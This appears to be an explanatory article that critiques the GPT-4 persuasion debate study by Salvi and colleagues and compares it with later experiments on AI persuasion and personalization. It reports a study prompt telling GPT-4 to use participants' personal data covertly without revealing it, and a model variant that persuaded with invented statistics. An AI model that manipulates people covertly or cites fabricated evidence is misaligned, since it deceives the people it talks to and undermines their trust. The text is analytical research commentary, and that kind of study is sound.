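# Criticisms and limitations of Francesco Salvi's GPT-4 persuasion debate study

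## What did the experiment do, and how far did opinions move?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a fluent argument for almost any position. Most early experiments on whether such arguments change people's minds had participants read a single text. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues instead put people into live written debates, some against another person and some against GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. The main finding was that people's stated opinions ended up closer to their opponent's side after a debate with GPT-4 than after a debate with another person, when GPT-4 had a few personal facts about them. The experiment bears on microtargeting, which means fitting a message to its individual reader. Microtargeting used to be laborious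 because someone had to profile the targets and write each version.

### The debates

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 adults in the United States through Prolific, an online service where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each person could debate only once, for US$3.15, and the median participant finished in 16 minutes. Participants first answered a short survey on gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the platform assigned an opponent to everyone who had finished the survey and drew a proposition and a side at random, so someone who opposed school uniforms could have to defend them.

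Participants had one minute to rate the proposition from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before they knew which side they would argue. They then had four minutes to write an opening, three to rebut their opponent and three to conclude. The researchers had asked them to be as persuasive as possible and not to spend the debate trying to work out whether their opponent was a person or an AI. After the debate, participants rated the proposition again and guessed which they had faced, before the researchers told them. The researchers discarded 20 debates that showed signs of chatbot use or plagiarism and 13 with empty or unusable answers, and replaced them with debates involving new participants.

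The 30 propositions came from a pool of 60 on American political and social issues. A separate group of 60 US residents rated the pool, and the researchers dropped the 10 propositions on which opinion was most lopsided, then the 20 that the raters found hardest to debate. They sorted the remaining 30 into low, medium and high opinion-strength clusters of ten, based on how far the raters stood from neutral. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, the study's March 2024 preprint by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, gives an example from each: whether the penny should stay in circulation (low), whether scientists should experiment on animals (medium), and whether colleges should consider race in admissions (high).

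The experiment had a 2 × 2 × 3 design, which crossed two kinds of opponent (human or GPT-4), two levels of information (with or without the survey answers) and three clusters. Each of the 12 conditions had 50 debates, for a total of 600. The 300 debates against GPT-4 involved 300 participants, and the 300 between people involved 600. In the human debates with personal information, only one debater in each pair had it, and the analysis kept only that debater's opponent, so the main results cover 750 of the 900 participants.

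GPT-4 wrote one or two sentences per stage. In the personalized condition, it also received the participant's six survey answers and an instruction to use them "astutely" to persuade. The prompt, printed in the preprint, marked political orientation as important and told GPT-4 not to mention any of the answers or reveal that it had them. "Personalized GPT-4" below means GPT-4 with those answers and that instruction.

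The design differs from the one the researchers had preregistered (put on public record before collecting data). The planned 3 × 3 design crossed three kinds of opponent (a human, GPT-4 and personalized GPT-4) with three topic clusters. The researchers would add human opponents with personal data only if resources allowed, and only on a sample of topics. They ended up running that condition on every topic and described the new design as 2 × 2 × 3. Changes of plan can leave researchers free to pick the analysis with the most favorable results, but that is of little concern here because Salvi and colleagues also ran the planned 3 × 3 analysis and found results consistent with the main ones.

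### From ratings to persuasion

A higher rating after the debate means opposite things for people on opposite sides, so the researchers recoded the ratings. They subtracted the rating from 6 for participants who argued in favour of the proposition and left it unchanged for those who argued against it. This way, a higher number always means closer to the opponent's side. For example, if someone argues for school uniforms and their rating falls from 4 to 3, the recoded rating rises from 2 to 3, one point towards the opponent.

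On this measure, participants are persuaded if they move towards their opponent's side, whatever they believed at first. For example, someone who dislikes uniforms might rate the proposition 2 and be randomly assigned to argue in favour, which gives a recoded rating of 4. If their raw rating falls to 1 after the debate, the recoded rating rises to 5 and they count as persuaded, although they have only become more convinced of their original view.

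The same thing can happen even when a person's two ratings match. The same person might warm to uniforms while writing the case for them, drift to a raw 3, and return to 2 after reading the opponent's replies. They finish closer to the opponent than someone who drifted to 3 and stayed there, and the comparison between conditions attributes that difference to the opponent. Because sides were assigned at random, about half of the participants who leaned one way had to argue the other, so such cases could be common, and a higher score for GPT-4 doesn't necessarily mean that it talked people out of their convictions.

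### What an 81% increase in odds means

Salvi and colleagues compared every condition with the human-human baseline, the debates between two people without personal information. Their measure was odds: the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. For each level *a* from 1 to 4, they modelled the odds that a participant's recoded rating after the debate would lie above *a*, given the rating before it:

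log [P(rating > *a*) / P(rating ≤ *a*)] = (a constant for level *a*) + (the effect of the first rating at level *a*) + β

The last term, β, represents the type of opponent and has the same value at all four levels. Raising *e* to the power β gives the factor by which that opponent multiplies the baseline odds. For personalized GPT-4 the factor was 1.812, which is where the "+81.2%" comes from. The table also gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and P, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. The last column converts each estimate into a percentage, assuming that 30% of people would pass a given level of agreement after debating a human.

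| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval | P | Share passing the level, if 30% do in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized GPT-4 | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 | 44% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 | 34% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 | 27% |

If 30% of people would pass the level after debating a human, the odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812, the factor for personalized GPT-4, gives odds of 0.78, which is a probability of 0.78/1.78, or 44%. The 81% increase in odds is therefore a gain of 14 percentage points. If only 10% would pass after debating a human, the same factor raises the figure to 17%. The interval is wide, and its ends correspond to 35% and 53% when the starting figure is 30%.

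Only personalized GPT-4 differed clearly from the baseline. Salvi and colleagues describe GPT-4 without personal data as "on par" with humans, which slightly overstates the result, because the interval runs from a modest disadvantage to an advantage almost as large as the headline one. Finding a clear result in one condition and an unclear result in another also doesn't prove that the two conditions differ. In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew their finding that personalized GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without personal data, but changed none of the comparisons with humans.

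The article's abstract leads with another number, 64.4%, which is how often personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive when AI and humans were not equally persuasive. This follows from the odds, since 1.812/2.812 is 0.644, and the same calculation gives 56% and 72% for the ends of the confidence interval. A figure of 50% would mean no advantage. The 64.4% excludes ties, which can easily occur on a five-point scale. If, for illustration, four in ten comparisons were ties, personalized GPT-4 would be ahead in 39% of all comparisons and the human in 21%.

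Much of the press coverage misreported how often GPT-4 was more persuasive as how much more persuasive it was. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* carries a press release from the journal's publisher, Springer Nature. Its opening sentence correctly describes GPT-4 as more persuasive "64% of the time", though it omits the condition about ties. Further down, it describes GPT-4 as "64.4% more persuasive than human opponents", and Gizmodo's *AI Can Beat You in a Debate* repeated this claim. Nothing in the experiment supports it. GPT-4 did not shift opinions 64.4% further than people did, and it did not change the minds of 64.4% of its opponents.

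### How far opinions moved

Odds don't show how many points opinions moved, so Salvi and colleagues repeated the analysis with an ordinary linear regression. They consider it less suitable for ratings, because the steps between 1 and 5 need not be equal, but it gives a result in points. Compared with the human-human baseline, personalized GPT-4 shifted ratings 0.36 points further towards its side, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60. An average shift of that size would result if about one participant in three ended one step closer to the opponent than they otherwise would have and the rest were unaffected.

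That result compares conditions, but the preprint also reports the average change within each. After debates between two people without personalization, the average change was −0.22, meaning that participants moved away from their opponent and towards the side they had been assigned. After debates with personalized GPT-4, it was +0.14. The article adds only 40 debates to the preprint's sample, all between people with personalization, so these two averages should hold for the final sample. The average change was negative in every condition except personalized GPT-4.

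Individual changes varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 1.18 points in the personalized GPT-4 condition. With 150 people, the 95% interval around the +0.14 average runs from roughly −0.05 to +0.33. Because this interval includes zero, the data do not show with any confidence that people moved towards personalized GPT-4's side at all, although they do show that people finished closer to it than they would have to a human opponent's.

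Across the two GPT-4 conditions, Salvi and colleagues report an average change of +0.08 among participants who thought they had debated an AI and zero among those who thought they had debated a person. In debates between people, participants who mistook their opponent for an AI moved by −0.10 on average, and those who guessed correctly moved by −0.29. People apparently agreed more with opponents they believed were AIs, though the authors warn that good arguments may instead have made participants suspect an AI. When the researchers added these guesses to their model, the estimate for personalized GPT-4 fell only to +70.2%.

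To explain why a debate would push people away from their opponent, Salvi and his colleagues point in the article to earlier research in which opinions hardened after people had expressed them or met with disagreement. In the preprint, they hypothesize more specifically that participants partly persuade themselves because they encounter their own arguments before their opponent's. Self-persuasion, in which people come to believe a position more because they had to argue for it, fits the data better than a general hardening of prior opinions. Because sides were assigned at random, a general hardening would move as many people towards their opponent as away, leaving the average near zero. Hardening that occurs only when people meet disagreement could still produce a negative average, because only participants assigned the side they already held faced an opponent who disagreed with them. The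 experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, since nobody wrote arguments without an opponent or read an opponent's arguments without writing their own.

Competitive debating offers a cleaner test because tournaments also assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed debaters at four international competitions. In the 2021 working-paper version, 473 debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true and could win money for accuracy. Each statement favoured one side of the motion. The two groups gave the same estimates before they knew their sides. After 15 minutes of preparation, before anyone had spoken, their estimates differed by 7 percentage points, with each side inclined to believe the statements that suited it. After an hour of debate, the gap was still about 5 points. Debaters also became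 more confident that teams on their own side would win in other rooms, but their donations to charities connected with the motion showed no clear effect before the debate.

The effects on factual beliefs and confidence were about a quarter of a standard deviation, well below what laboratory studies usually find. They persisted, though. In their online appendix, Schwardmann and colleagues report a gap in factual beliefs of about 4 points on the second day of the online competitions. They also checked for a demand effect, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researchers expect. When they excluded debaters who had guessed the hypothesis, the gap before the debate was nearly the same. The effect sizes do not apply to Salvi's study, because these were practised debaters judging facts, while his participants were paid volunteers rating opinions after a few minutes'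 typing. But the tournaments do show that preparing to argue a randomly assigned side is enough to shift beliefs before the opponent speaks.

About three-fifths of the 0.36-point difference between personalized GPT-4 and human opponents (0.22 points) comes from participants shifting towards their own assigned side after debating humans, which they did not do after debating personalized GPT-4. The remaining 0.14 points are net movement towards GPT-4's side. If self-persuasion explains the shift after human debates, the difference mostly reflects personalized GPT-4 offsetting the pull of participants' own arguments when human opponents did not. The comparison is still a fair measure of relative persuasiveness, since participants in every condition wrote arguments for a randomly assigned side.

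### The limitations that the authors list

Salvi and colleagues name four limitations in the article. They assigned sides at random, so human debaters often defended positions they did not hold. This may have weakened their arguments, although the authors found no sign of it in two checks. The debates paired anonymous strangers and followed a fixed sequence of opening, rebuttal and conclusion, unlike ordinary online conversation. The authors accept that this limits the study's ecological validity, or how well its result applies to the situations it is meant to represent. The time limits may have held people back, especially those who also had to read and use personal information. Finally, the participants were a paid panel from Prolific who knew they were in an experiment and did not mirror the American population, a point the authors added after the preprint.

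The list does not include self-reporting or durability. The researchers measured the outcome by having each participant report their own opinion on a single question, which they had also asked about ten minutes earlier, and they did not ask it again at a later date.

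## Was it a fair contest between GPT-4 and people?

GPT-4's lead over people could come from its skill or from the weakness of the human debaters. They were ordinary Prolific workers who argued for assigned sides under time limits, for a fee that did not depend on the result. Salvi and colleagues answered some objections with checks on their data. Later experiments tested other objections by recruiting more skilled persuaders and giving them a reason to win.

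### Sides that debaters did not choose

Someone who dislikes school uniforms may defend them half-heartedly. If many human debaters were in that position, the human-human baseline was artificially low.

Salvi and colleagues checked in two ways whether insincere arguments from human opponents explained GPT-4's lead. They added the opponent's own rating of the proposition, taken before the debate, to their statistical model and found no significant effect (P = 0.22). They also reran the main analysis using only opponents whose assigned side matched their own view. The estimate for personalized GPT-4 rose from +81.2% to +122.8%, whereas it should have fallen if insincere arguments explained the lead.

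That is encouraging for the authors, but a P value of 0.22 doesn't rule out an effect. The rerun also had far fewer debates, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from +6.2% to +367.3%. If 30% of people would pass a given level of agreement after debating a human, the share after debating personalized GPT-4 could be anywhere from 31%, which is almost no advantage, to 67%. The authors accept that the sample was small and suggest a new study that pairs people who really disagree.

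### Believing that the opponent was an AI

About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 recognized it as an AI. In debates between people, guesses were no better than chance, with 52% correct. Participants who believed they had faced an AI had 37.4% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent (interval +3.0% to +83.3%). People may find it easier to concede to a machine, in which case some of GPT-4's success came from being recognized as one.

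Controlling for participants' guesses about whether their opponent was a human or an AI left most of personalized GPT-4's lead intact, at +70.2%. But participants guessed after the debate, so if strong arguments led them to identify GPT-4 as an AI, the adjustment may also have removed some of the lead that came from its real skill.

A rough calculation also suggests that people's belief that they faced an AI explains little of GPT-4's lead. In debates between people, those who thought they faced an AI ended 0.19 points closer to their opponent than those who thought they faced a person. If the belief caused that whole difference, it would account for about 0.05 points of GPT-4's 0.36-point lead, since 75% of GPT-4's opponents held the belief, compared with 48% in the human debates.

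Correlations like these can't isolate the effect of the belief. To do that, researchers have to vary the label and keep the persuader the same, as the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino and his co-author did. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded as a result. Tomaino traces this to a belief that an AI's position is fixed, which makes arguing with it seem pointless.

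The label can therefore matter, but it probably mattered less in the GPT-4 debates, where everyone had to write a rebuttal and nobody learned until the end whether their opponent was a person or an AI. It may also matter less for beliefs that people hold more strongly than their beliefs about exercise. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that conversations with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognized it as an AI.

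### The Prolific panel

When the article came out, David Losada, a computer scientist in Spain, called its sample biased in Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025), because the participants were mainly Americans who regularly use one research platform. He asked for tests in other languages and countries. In the same piece, Carlos Carrasco-Farré, who lectures at Toulouse Business School, argued that the mechanism would extend to places such as Spain because it also has a strong digital presence, growing exposure to AI-written content and rising polarization. Those are good reasons to expect Spaniards to encounter persuasive AI, but they are weak evidence that it would persuade them better than other Spaniards would.

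Salvi and colleagues defend their use of Prolific by citing research that found its data was better than that of competing services and its results often held elsewhere. They recruited only in the United States because most of the topics concerned American issues. Their sample was young, with 45% under 35 and fewer than 5% aged 65 or over. Random assignment should keep this skew from favouring one condition over another, but the size of GPT-4's lead could differ in other groups.

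Havin, Kleinman and colleagues (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, ran an experiment entirely in Hebrew with 200 participants, partly through conversations on Telegram. Participants' opinions changed significantly, and by similar amounts whether they engaged with an AI or a person. This gives some support to Carrasco-Farré's expectation that AI persuasion generalizes, but not to the idea that its advantage over people does.

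The panel supplied the human persuaders as well as the audience. Even a perfectly representative sample would therefore show only how GPT-4 compares with the average person, and most people who persuade for a living are better than average at it.

### Little time and nothing to win

The human debaters wrote more than GPT-4 despite the short stages, so they had enough time to type. But they may have had too little time to think, especially with personal data to digest, which weakens any conclusion about how well people use such data. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*, quotes Salvi's explanation that most people "don't know how to strategically tailor arguments on the fly". That may be true, but the experiment didn't test whether they could tailor arguments with more time to prepare.

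The human debaters also had little reason to try. They were paid US$3.15 however well they argued, and each took part in only one debate, so they couldn't improve with practice.

The article's list of limitations mentions that participants were paid for completing debates, but not that they had no financial reason to persuade. Salvi has since helped raise that objection as a joint lead author on *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites the GPT-4 study as an example of research without incentives for successful persuasion, and warns that such designs may underestimate how persuasive people are.

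### A quiz with prizes on both sides

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 Americans through Prolific. Of these, 354 acted as persuaders, using live chat to try to steer another participant's answers in a ten-question quiz. Other quiz takers chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 took the quiz alone. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers privately told the persuader whether to argue for the right one or the wrong one. On top of a £5 fee, they paid £10 each to the 50 most successful persuaders and to the most accurate quiz takers. Both persuaders and quiz takers could therefore earn more by doing well, and the study measured persuasion by quiz answers rather than by people's ratings of their own opinions.

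Quiz takers chose Claude's target answer 67.5% of the time and a human persuader's 59.9% of the time, a difference of 7.6 points (interval 4.7 to 10.6). Someone who ignored the persuader would choose the target answer about half the time, since about half the targets were right and half were wrong. Claude therefore raised the rate by roughly 18 points and the human persuaders by roughly 10. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%).

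The advantage depended on the model. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, overall compliance was 62.6%, compared with 59.3% for the earlier human persuaders on the same types of question, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Claude's lead over people also shrank with repetition, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by about one point with each further question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently resisted one of Claude's false arguments, they followed it less often, but resisting a human's false argument had no such effect. The GPT-4 experiment gave each participant a single debate, so it captured the kind of first encounter in which Claude's lead was largest. But a debate about opinions seldom shows one side to be plainly wrong, so the lead might shrink more slowly there.

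The quiz can also be used to check whether recognizing an AI affects compliance. Among quiz takers with a human persuader, the 51% who wrongly thought they were dealing with an AI complied no more than the rest. Liu and colleagues caution that this comparison had low statistical power.

The quiz only partly answers the objection about pay. It shows that an AI can beat people who stand to win money, but it had no group of unpaid persuaders, so we can't tell how much harder the prize made people try. Human persuaders wrote an average of only 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. Many may have made little effort because only about one in seven would win the £10 prize.

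### Champions and canvassers

Salvi told Dolan that AI persuasion was already "superhuman", but his experiment included no experts, and the article suggests testing competitive debaters and political campaigners. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran 100 written debates between 20 experienced debaters and Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model newer than GPT-4. Five independent raters judged each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. Raters scored it higher than people on qualities such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on convincingness and evidence. Overall, then, onlookers judged the model about equal to experienced debaters.

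*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger project with newer models, covering 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people recruited through Prolific. In the three experiments on opinions, the people being persuaded rated one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. They did not have to argue for an assigned side, so the self-persuasion that complicates the GPT-4 experiment should not arise.

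Hackenburg and colleagues also did an unusual amount to help the humans. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions by vote, which weakens the objection about randomly assigned sides, and were paid for about eight hours of research. Every group except the randomly chosen laypeople competed for a top prize of £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation. The table shows the average shift each group produced, compared with a neutral chat, and the AI's lead over that group.

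| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 laypeople, the best of 1,154 in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
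| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The figure for coached debaters compares them only with the AI in their own experiment. By the same comparison, the AI led these debaters by 6.0 points before coaching. Coaching let them read their old transcripts and see what the AI would have written at any moment, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

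These results partly support the objection that the opponents were weak. The AI's lead over elite debaters was little more than half its lead over ordinary Prolific workers, so an experiment that tests AI only against Prolific workers will exaggerate its lead over skilled people. But the AI still had a lead over every group. The results come from systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so they can't show that the GPT-4 of 2023 would have beaten a champion.

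To test whether the advantage extended to behaviour, the researchers ran another experiment in which people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The stake was small, but donating meant giving up money, unlike choosing a higher number on a rating scale.

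### Did the AI win by saying more?

The AI in these conversations averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. Elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. The AI's checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more, and the researchers conclude that the AI's edge came from how much information it could deliver.

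The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. Still, that explanation fits better than the one from the quiz study, where Liu and colleagues linked Claude's success to expressions of certainty such as "absolutely" and "completely". Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI used fewer of these expressions than people did, and that accounting for them did not reduce its lead.

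Quantity doesn't explain the GPT-4 result as easily. GPT-4 wrote less than its human opponents, only one or two sentences in each of three stages, and the fixed turns kept it from using its speed to send more messages. Its sentences may have carried more information, since Salvi and colleagues found that it relied heavily on logic and facts while people told more stories and appealed more to similarity. Its opponents were also easier to beat. The slowed-down AI matched coached debaters, who moved opinions about 5 points further than random laypeople did. If those figures carry over from one experiment to another, even a brief, slow AI should out-persuade ordinary Prolific workers, so GPT-4 could have won its debates without the advantage in quantity that newer models needed to beat experts.

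### The average across studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The two were almost equally persuasive, with an average AI advantage of 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to +0.09). The 12 comparisons include GPT-4 with and without personal data, and the quiz with Claude.

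The results behind the average vary widely, and about three-quarters of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Seven of the comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are older than GPT-4. When Hölbling and colleagues considered the type of model, the subject and the format together, AI did relatively better in conversations than in single messages, but they warn that 12 results are too few for such a detailed analysis. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average excludes the expert debaters and the 2026 models that beat them.

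## Does the advantage from personal information hold up?

The 81.2% increase in odds comes from comparing GPT-4 that had personal data with people who had none. The debater and the information both differ, but later papers have credited the whole increase to the information. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as confirmation of how much personalization matters. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, describe it as language models being about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographics.

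The effect of the personal information can be measured by comparing GPT-4 with it and GPT-4 without it. Their odds ratios in the final results were 1.812 and 1.219. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.49, so the odds of higher agreement were about 49% higher when GPT-4 had the information. In the preprint, Salvi and colleagues reported a P value of 0.04, or one in 25, for this comparison. For the comparison between personalized GPT-4 and humans, the published interval implies a P value of about one in 700.

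The comparison between the two GPT-4 versions is weaker because the difference is smaller and based on fewer people. Each version debated 150 people, compared with 300 in the human-human baseline. A rough reconstruction from the published intervals, assuming ratings vary about equally in every condition, gives a range from no difference to slightly more than double the odds. This is consistent with the September 2026 correction, in which the researchers withdrew their claim that the difference was significant.

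The two versions of GPT-4 differed in their instructions as well as in their access to personal data. According to the prompts in Salvi and colleagues' preprint, the researchers told only personalized GPT-4 to write arguments likely to "persuade and convince" its opponent. The other version's prompt specified which side to argue and how briefly, but didn't mention persuasion. Some of the 49% may therefore come from telling GPT-4 to persuade. The omission may also have put GPT-4 without personal data at a disadvantage against the human debaters, whom the researchers had asked to be as persuasive as possible.

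### Same style, different arguments?

If personal data helped, it should have changed what GPT-4 wrote. Salvi and colleagues looked for such changes with a program that counts pronouns and emotional words and scores a text for qualities such as analytical thinking. They also measured how easy each text was to read. GPT-4's writing differed from people's on these measures, but it was very similar whether or not GPT-4 had personal data.

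The authors hypothesize that GPT-4 chose different arguments for different people. They give the example of a debate about a universal basic income, which can be defended as a way to help people start businesses or to protect them from poverty. A program that counts pronouns and emotional words could easily miss a switch from one argument to the other.

Raters could sort the arguments by theme, without knowing who received them, to check whether the themes follow the opponents' profiles. That would show whether GPT-4 tailored its arguments, but not whether the tailoring made them more persuasive. A better test would give GPT-4 the same instruction to persuade, but with another person's profile. The advantage should disappear if it depends on the fit between argument and opponent, and mostly remain if it comes from the instruction.

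### Were the topics low-stakes?

Another objection is that GPT-4 may have won only because people cared little about the topics. The breakdown by opinion strength appears to support this. On topics where opinions were strongest, personalized GPT-4's lead over the human-human baseline was +64.2%, which was not significant (interval −14.7% to +216.1%).

That estimate is imprecise, but it isn't much smaller than the overall one. If 30% of people would pass a given level of agreement after debating a human, the estimate implies that 41% would after debating personalized GPT-4, with a range from 27% to 58%. Its interval includes the overall figure of +81.2%, so the breakdown gives no good reason to think that GPT-4 did worse on these topics.

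The clusters also don't separate serious topics from trivial ones. In the preprint's list, abortion, the death penalty and felons' right to vote are in the low-strength cluster with the penny. School uniforms are in the high-strength cluster with race in college admissions and transgender people's use of bathrooms.

This odd sorting comes from a small survey. Salvi and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, US$0.80 to rate 20 topics. They aimed for 20 raters per topic and scored each topic by how far its ratings were, on average, from 3, the neutral answer. Abortion divides Americans deeply, but its 16 raters happened to answer mildly. Thirteen chose 2 or 4 and only one chose an end of the scale, so the topic scored 0.94. School uniforms scored 1.15 because seven of 20 raters strongly agreed with requiring them.

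Small changes in the ratings would have rearranged the clusters. Four topics tied at exactly 1.00, but the death penalty, a ban on fossil fuels and expanding the Supreme Court fell in the low cluster, while quotas for women in leadership fell in the medium cluster. If three of the 18 people who rated the death penalty had answered one step further from neutral, it would have ranked above school uniforms.

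Salvi and colleagues give a more direct reason for doubt in the preprint, where they found that the clusters "correlate very poorly" with how strongly the debaters themselves felt before debating. The debaters' own ratings predicted far better whether they would change their answer in either direction. People who started one step from neutral had 73.3% higher odds of changing than people who started at neutral, while those at the ends of the scale changed about as often as neutral people. But someone at 1 or 5 can move in only one direction, which may hide some movement.

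The breakdown therefore can't show whether GPT-4 persuades people who hold strong views. Repeating the main comparison separately for people with mild and strong initial ratings would be more informative, and the data for it are public.

Many of the propositions concern serious public questions, although participants' answers had no consequences for them. Salvi and colleagues excluded propositions that people couldn't debate without research or specific data, such as whether human activity is the main cause of climate change. A well-informed debater has the most to add in those disputes, regardless of what it knows about the other person.

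### What other experiments found

Earlier experiments with single written messages, several of which Salvi and colleagues summarize in the preprint, had already given conflicting results. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 use people's demographic and political details to write them tailored messages on prominent political issues. These messages were persuasive, but no more so than generic ones. Simchon and colleagues had ChatGPT reword political advertisements to suit readers' personality traits, and the tailored versions were slightly more persuasive.

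Matz and colleagues (2024) found more support for tailoring. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reports that across their four studies with 1,788 participants, messages tailored by ChatGPT were significantly more influential than generic ones. The topics included exercise, environmental protection and charitable donations. Argyle and colleagues (2025), however, found little or no gain from tailoring.

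Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested messages written for the wrong profile, which the GPT-4 debates did not. Each participant read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could give away part of a US$0.10 bonus. People wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some fitted the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were written for a very different reader.

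In the first of the two experiments, with 658 participants, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. The difference is about a quarter of a cent, and it combines posts by people and by GPT-4.5. Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts, but the second used new human posts, which the writers had tailored to people like themselves. Participants in the second experiment also rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7. Posts written for the wrong reader scored lower, at 4.55, which was the clearest effect.

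*Tailored Truths* comes closer to repeating the GPT-4 debates. Timm and colleagues had 33 participants debate GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in the same sequence of opening, rebuttal and conclusion. Unlike in the GPT-4 study, participants argued for the side they already favoured. The personalized version received their age, gender, profession, education, main country of residence and answers to a short personality test. It moved participants towards its side in 34.0% of debates, compared with 42.7% for the version without these details.

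Both percentages have margins of error of about 17 points, so this is only weak evidence that personal data did harm, or that it didn't help. The transcripts suggest how it could backfire. Timm and colleagues found that the personalized model spent much of each reply empathizing and restating the participant's opinion, which left less room for facts. The version that did best, at 51%, combined personal data with invented statistics and used three copies of the model to plan its replies, so its result doesn't show what the personal data contributed.

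### A much more precise estimate

By far the largest test is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), by some of the researchers who later had AI compete with elite debaters. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

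The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. The simplest put the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it into the model's prompt. In the second, the researchers further trained models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine demographic and political details. In the third, a separate model used the same information to choose the most persuasive of several candidate replies. On average, these methods added 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

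The table sets that gain beside others from the same research. The third column gives the persuasive effect without the change.

| Change to the AI | Gain, in points (95% interval) | Effect without it, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information, all methods | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) | 8.5 |
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) | 10.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | 8.3 |
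| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, for two open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 | 8.6 |

Personal information made the models about 5% more persuasive in relative terms. Hackenburg and colleagues report gains of up to 51% from training methods and 27% from prompting. They conclude that personalization works, because the interval excludes zero, but that other factors probably matter more.

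The gain in Salvi's debates looks much larger, but a rough calculation shows that the two results could be compatible. The average change was +0.14 points with personalized GPT-4 and about −0.02 without personal data, the latter implied by the averages for the two versions combined. The difference of 0.16 on a five-point scale equals about 4 points on a 0-to-100 scale, more than nine times the 0.43-point estimate from the larger research. But with 150 people in each condition, the interval around the 4-point difference runs from about −3 to +11 points, and 0.43 is well within that range.

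### Why the results might differ

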